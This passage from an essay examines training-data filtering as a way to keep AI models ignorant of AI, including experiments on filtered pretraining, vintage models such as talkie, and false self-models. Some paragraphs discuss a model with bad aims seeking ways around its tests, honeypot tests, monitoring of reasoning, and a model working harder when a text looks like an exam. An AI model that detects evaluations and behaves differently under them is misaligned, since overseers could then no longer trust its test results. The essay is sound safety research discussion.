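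This method tolerates labeling mistakes better than filtering does. One test used English and Spanish stories, with 144 million Spanish tokens left unlabeled. After the parts of the model reserved for Spanish were removed, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount. The unlabeled Spanish had mostly changed the reserved parts, apparently because they were already better at Spanish. If a filter had missed the same 144 million tokens, the model would have learned from all of them and kept what it learned.

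The method also saves money because a single training run produces both an ordinary model and an ignorant one. The supplier can keep a copy from before the deletion. In a test, removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia took 5 or 6 percent more computing. For a general model that costs $1 billion, mostly for computing, that would add around $60 million, instead of the $1 billion needed to train a second model separately.

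That model had 254 million parameters, and it resisted relearning biology about as well as a model trained on strictly filtered data. Nobody knows whether the separation would hold in a model a thousand times larger. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to use removed knowledge when a prompt supplies it, as the filtered models did.

### Filtering out AI itself

Biology and medicine are easier to filter out of training data than AI, because AI turns up in news, novels, job advertisements and code. In the closest experiment, Tice and colleagues applied their blocklist to a whole training set and pretrained a model on what was left.

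The filter removed every document that contained certain terms, including the names of AI companies, "large language model", "HAL 9000" and "transformer". Filtering on "transformer" presumably also removed many pages about electrical equipment. Documents with words such as "robot" or "AI" were removed only if they also contained a negative word such as "dangerous" or "deceives". The researchers wanted to catch all 230 sample documents about hostile AI or other nonhuman minds while losing less than a tenth of the data, and they accepted many false alarms. A neutral article about robots could still get through, so the model kept some basic knowledge of AI.

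Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. After assistant training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven benchmarks, against 0.49 for the unfiltered one. The benchmarks covered facts, arithmetic, everyday reasoning, spelling and following instructions, but not programming, where one would expect the most damage.

Before assistant training, the filtered model chose the harmful action less often than the unfiltered model, in 31 percent of cases versus 45 on one set of questions and 22 percent versus 40 on another. It may also have had a weaker idea of what an AI is. When told "You are an artificial intelligence" and asked personality questions, it gave answers closer to chance than the other models did. Tice and colleagues interpret this as a lack of firm expectations about how AI systems behave. Their experiment measured behavior, and nobody seems to have filtered out text on AI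 and then tested what the resulting model knows about itself. An obvious next step would be to test such a model on the Situational Awareness Dataset.

The same paper contains the best argument against filtering. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced harmful choices far more than filtering did. Doing both helped slightly more, but the difference largely disappeared after assistant training, and the researchers concluded that the gain was too small to justify the effort. A developer who accepts this will give a model more text about AI. The case for keeping models ignorant then has to rest on a benefit that good examples do not provide, such as protection against a model that has bad aims anyway and is looking for ways around its tests. Tice and colleagues thought filtering might still be important for detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

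That exception fits a suggestion by O'Brien and colleagues. They noticed that filtering works well for scientific facts but poorly for toxic language, and suggested that it suits precise knowledge found in only a small part of the training data. How a particular laboratory stages a honeypot test is knowledge of this sort, whereas the idea that computers can hold conversations is simple and appears everywhere. If they are right, a filter could keep a translator ignorant of how people test it much more easily than of what kind of thing it is.

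The broader goal would be hard to reach because even an accurate filter would miss a lot of text. Tice and colleagues' blocklist flagged 46.5 billion tokens. If a filter missed 1 percent of that, 465 million tokens would remain, while Shilov and colleagues' small filtered models needed only 85 to 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered one. Much of the flagged text doesn't explain anything about AI, so the comparison exaggerates the problem. But larger models tend to learn more from each example, and current training sets are many times larger than 500 billion tokens.

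Some services need knowledge of AI. A coding service has to write programs that train neural networks or send requests to a language model, and a research assistant has to read papers about them. The developer could test an ignorant model and then teach it about AI, as the 2023 proposal suggests, or let it look the subject up when a job requires it. O’Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for biology, with a database that only trusted users can switch on. Either way, the service is no longer ignorant when it does the work, and customers use a model that knows more than the one tested for safety. The tests would still give some evidence of the model's aims before it learned about AI, but they wouldn't show whether it kept those aims afterwards.

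For other services, assistant training could reintroduce the knowledge of AI that filtering removed. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced what small open models say about themselves through each stage of training. An assistant's stock denials of being conscious were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used afterwards, and fine-tuning on those dialogues made the models speak as AI systems by default. For a typical model of this kind, the dialogues total about 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining. They are much easier to clean because there are so few of them and someone chose each one. But a company that filtered its pretraining data at great expense and then used a standard set of dialogues would have wasted much of the effort.

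### talkie, a model from 1930

A vintage language model is an extreme application of the date filter. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. The training text may well mention robots, since the word entered English in the 1920s, but digital computers did not yet exist.

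Some later facts still got into the training data. Libraries record wrong dates, and a modern edition of an old book may have a new introduction or footnotes. Modern AI tools for reading scanned pages also sometimes inserted modern facts into the old text. The team trained a classifier to find anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Since a filter for everything after 1930 missed text about the United Nations, a filter for AI in modern text will probably miss some mentions of ChatGPT.

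A leaked fact does not always affect a model's answers. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie described a second world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", and 2026 as an age of steamships that cross from London to New York in ten days. This is only one conversation, but the model seems to have had some facts about an event without connecting them to the question.

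Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model of the same design, trained on modern web text with the same amount of computing. Talkie did worse on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in core language understanding and numeracy. Poor transcription of scanned text probably explains part of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much ability a model loses by not knowing the modern world.

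Programming is a cleaner test of how far general ability can replace missing knowledge. The team gave vintage models a few example Python functions, asked for a new one, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. The most impressive came from talkie, which was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use an abstract because they had already learned a lot of neighboring science, whereas talkie had learned nothing about programs. Supplying missing knowledge in the prompt evidently works much better when the gap is small.

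The greatest threat to talkie's ignorance came after pretraining. Levine and colleagues avoided ordinary assistant dialogues and made their own from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's answers, which raised its average score for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They also fine-tuned it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shaped talkie in ways that do not belong to 1930. After this process, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern web page. They hope to use vintage models as graders in future, which would remove this source of modern influence.

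Talkie still could not be the basis for the contract translator, which needs German and has to deal with software licenses and data protection. A cutoff of 2000 would help with the software, but that model would have read about neural networks, chess computers and HAL 9000. Vintage models may also be limited in capability, since Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect somewhat more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Vintage models are useful mainly for experiments, which can be very cheap. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a hobby model with 340 million parameters and a cutoff of 1900 that cost about $80.

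### Does a false self-model count as ignorance?

When a user asked talkie to describe itself in human terms, it replied that it was an unmarried man of Scottish and English descent, born in Virginia in 1856, who had studied law but never practiced. The question invited a human answer, so this is weak evidence of how talkie would otherwise describe itself.

Talkie's self-description also seems easy to change. Breen's *Who does Talkie say it is?* collects its answers to "Who are you?" when one of its roughly 548,000 neurons is turned up or down. Some answers describe an Egyptian who cleanses sins, others a water-hen or Rebellion personified. The site highlights the strangest answers, so they don't show how often changing one neuron has this effect.

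Such statements may not be about talkie at all. Šekrst argues that a machine's report about itself is evidence only if its "I" refers to the machine and the report depends on the state it describes. Her base models failed the first condition because their "I" referred to whatever character fit the text. When asked to write its own diary, an assistant version of one model described an ordinary human day. On this reading, talkie is writing the kind of autobiography that fits the question, as a novelist would, and has no false belief about itself.

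Suppose an AI translator consistently treated itself as a human professional, and this affected its work. It would be perfectly ignorant of its hardware by the information-theoretic standard, because it would give the same birth date whatever chip it ran on. It would still have a self-model, although that model would be false.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the ignorance is for. An AI translator that believed it was human would have no reason to think about retraining or how AI laboratories run their tests. But a clerk in 1930 knew what an exam was and took more care in one, so a translator that thought it was such a clerk could still work harder whenever a text looked like an exam. It might also bring in human motives that have no place in the job, such as fear of death or a wish for promotion, as one would expect from Drexler's mimicry channel. And it could make promises that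 only a person can keep, for instance by certifying a translation as a sworn translator.

A false belief is also less stable than no belief, because evidence can contradict it. For example, a model that believes it is a man born in 1856 would have to be 170 years old to translate a contract dated November 2026. A model with no concept of a computer program might never work out that it is one, but a model trained on modern text would already know of that explanation.

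Developers could try to strengthen the false belief by training on documents that support it, but the one relevant result is discouraging. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology to make them more ignorant, but the models' scores on questions about hazardous biology often rose. They suspect the false documents still made the models familiar with the subject, which helped them guess. Training a translator on many documents with the false claim that it is not a language model could likewise teach it a good deal about language models.

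A company would also have to tell its customers that a machine did the translating. Training the translator to say so would reintroduce the fact the company had tried to keep out. The company could instead put the notice on its website, without including it in any text the translator processes.
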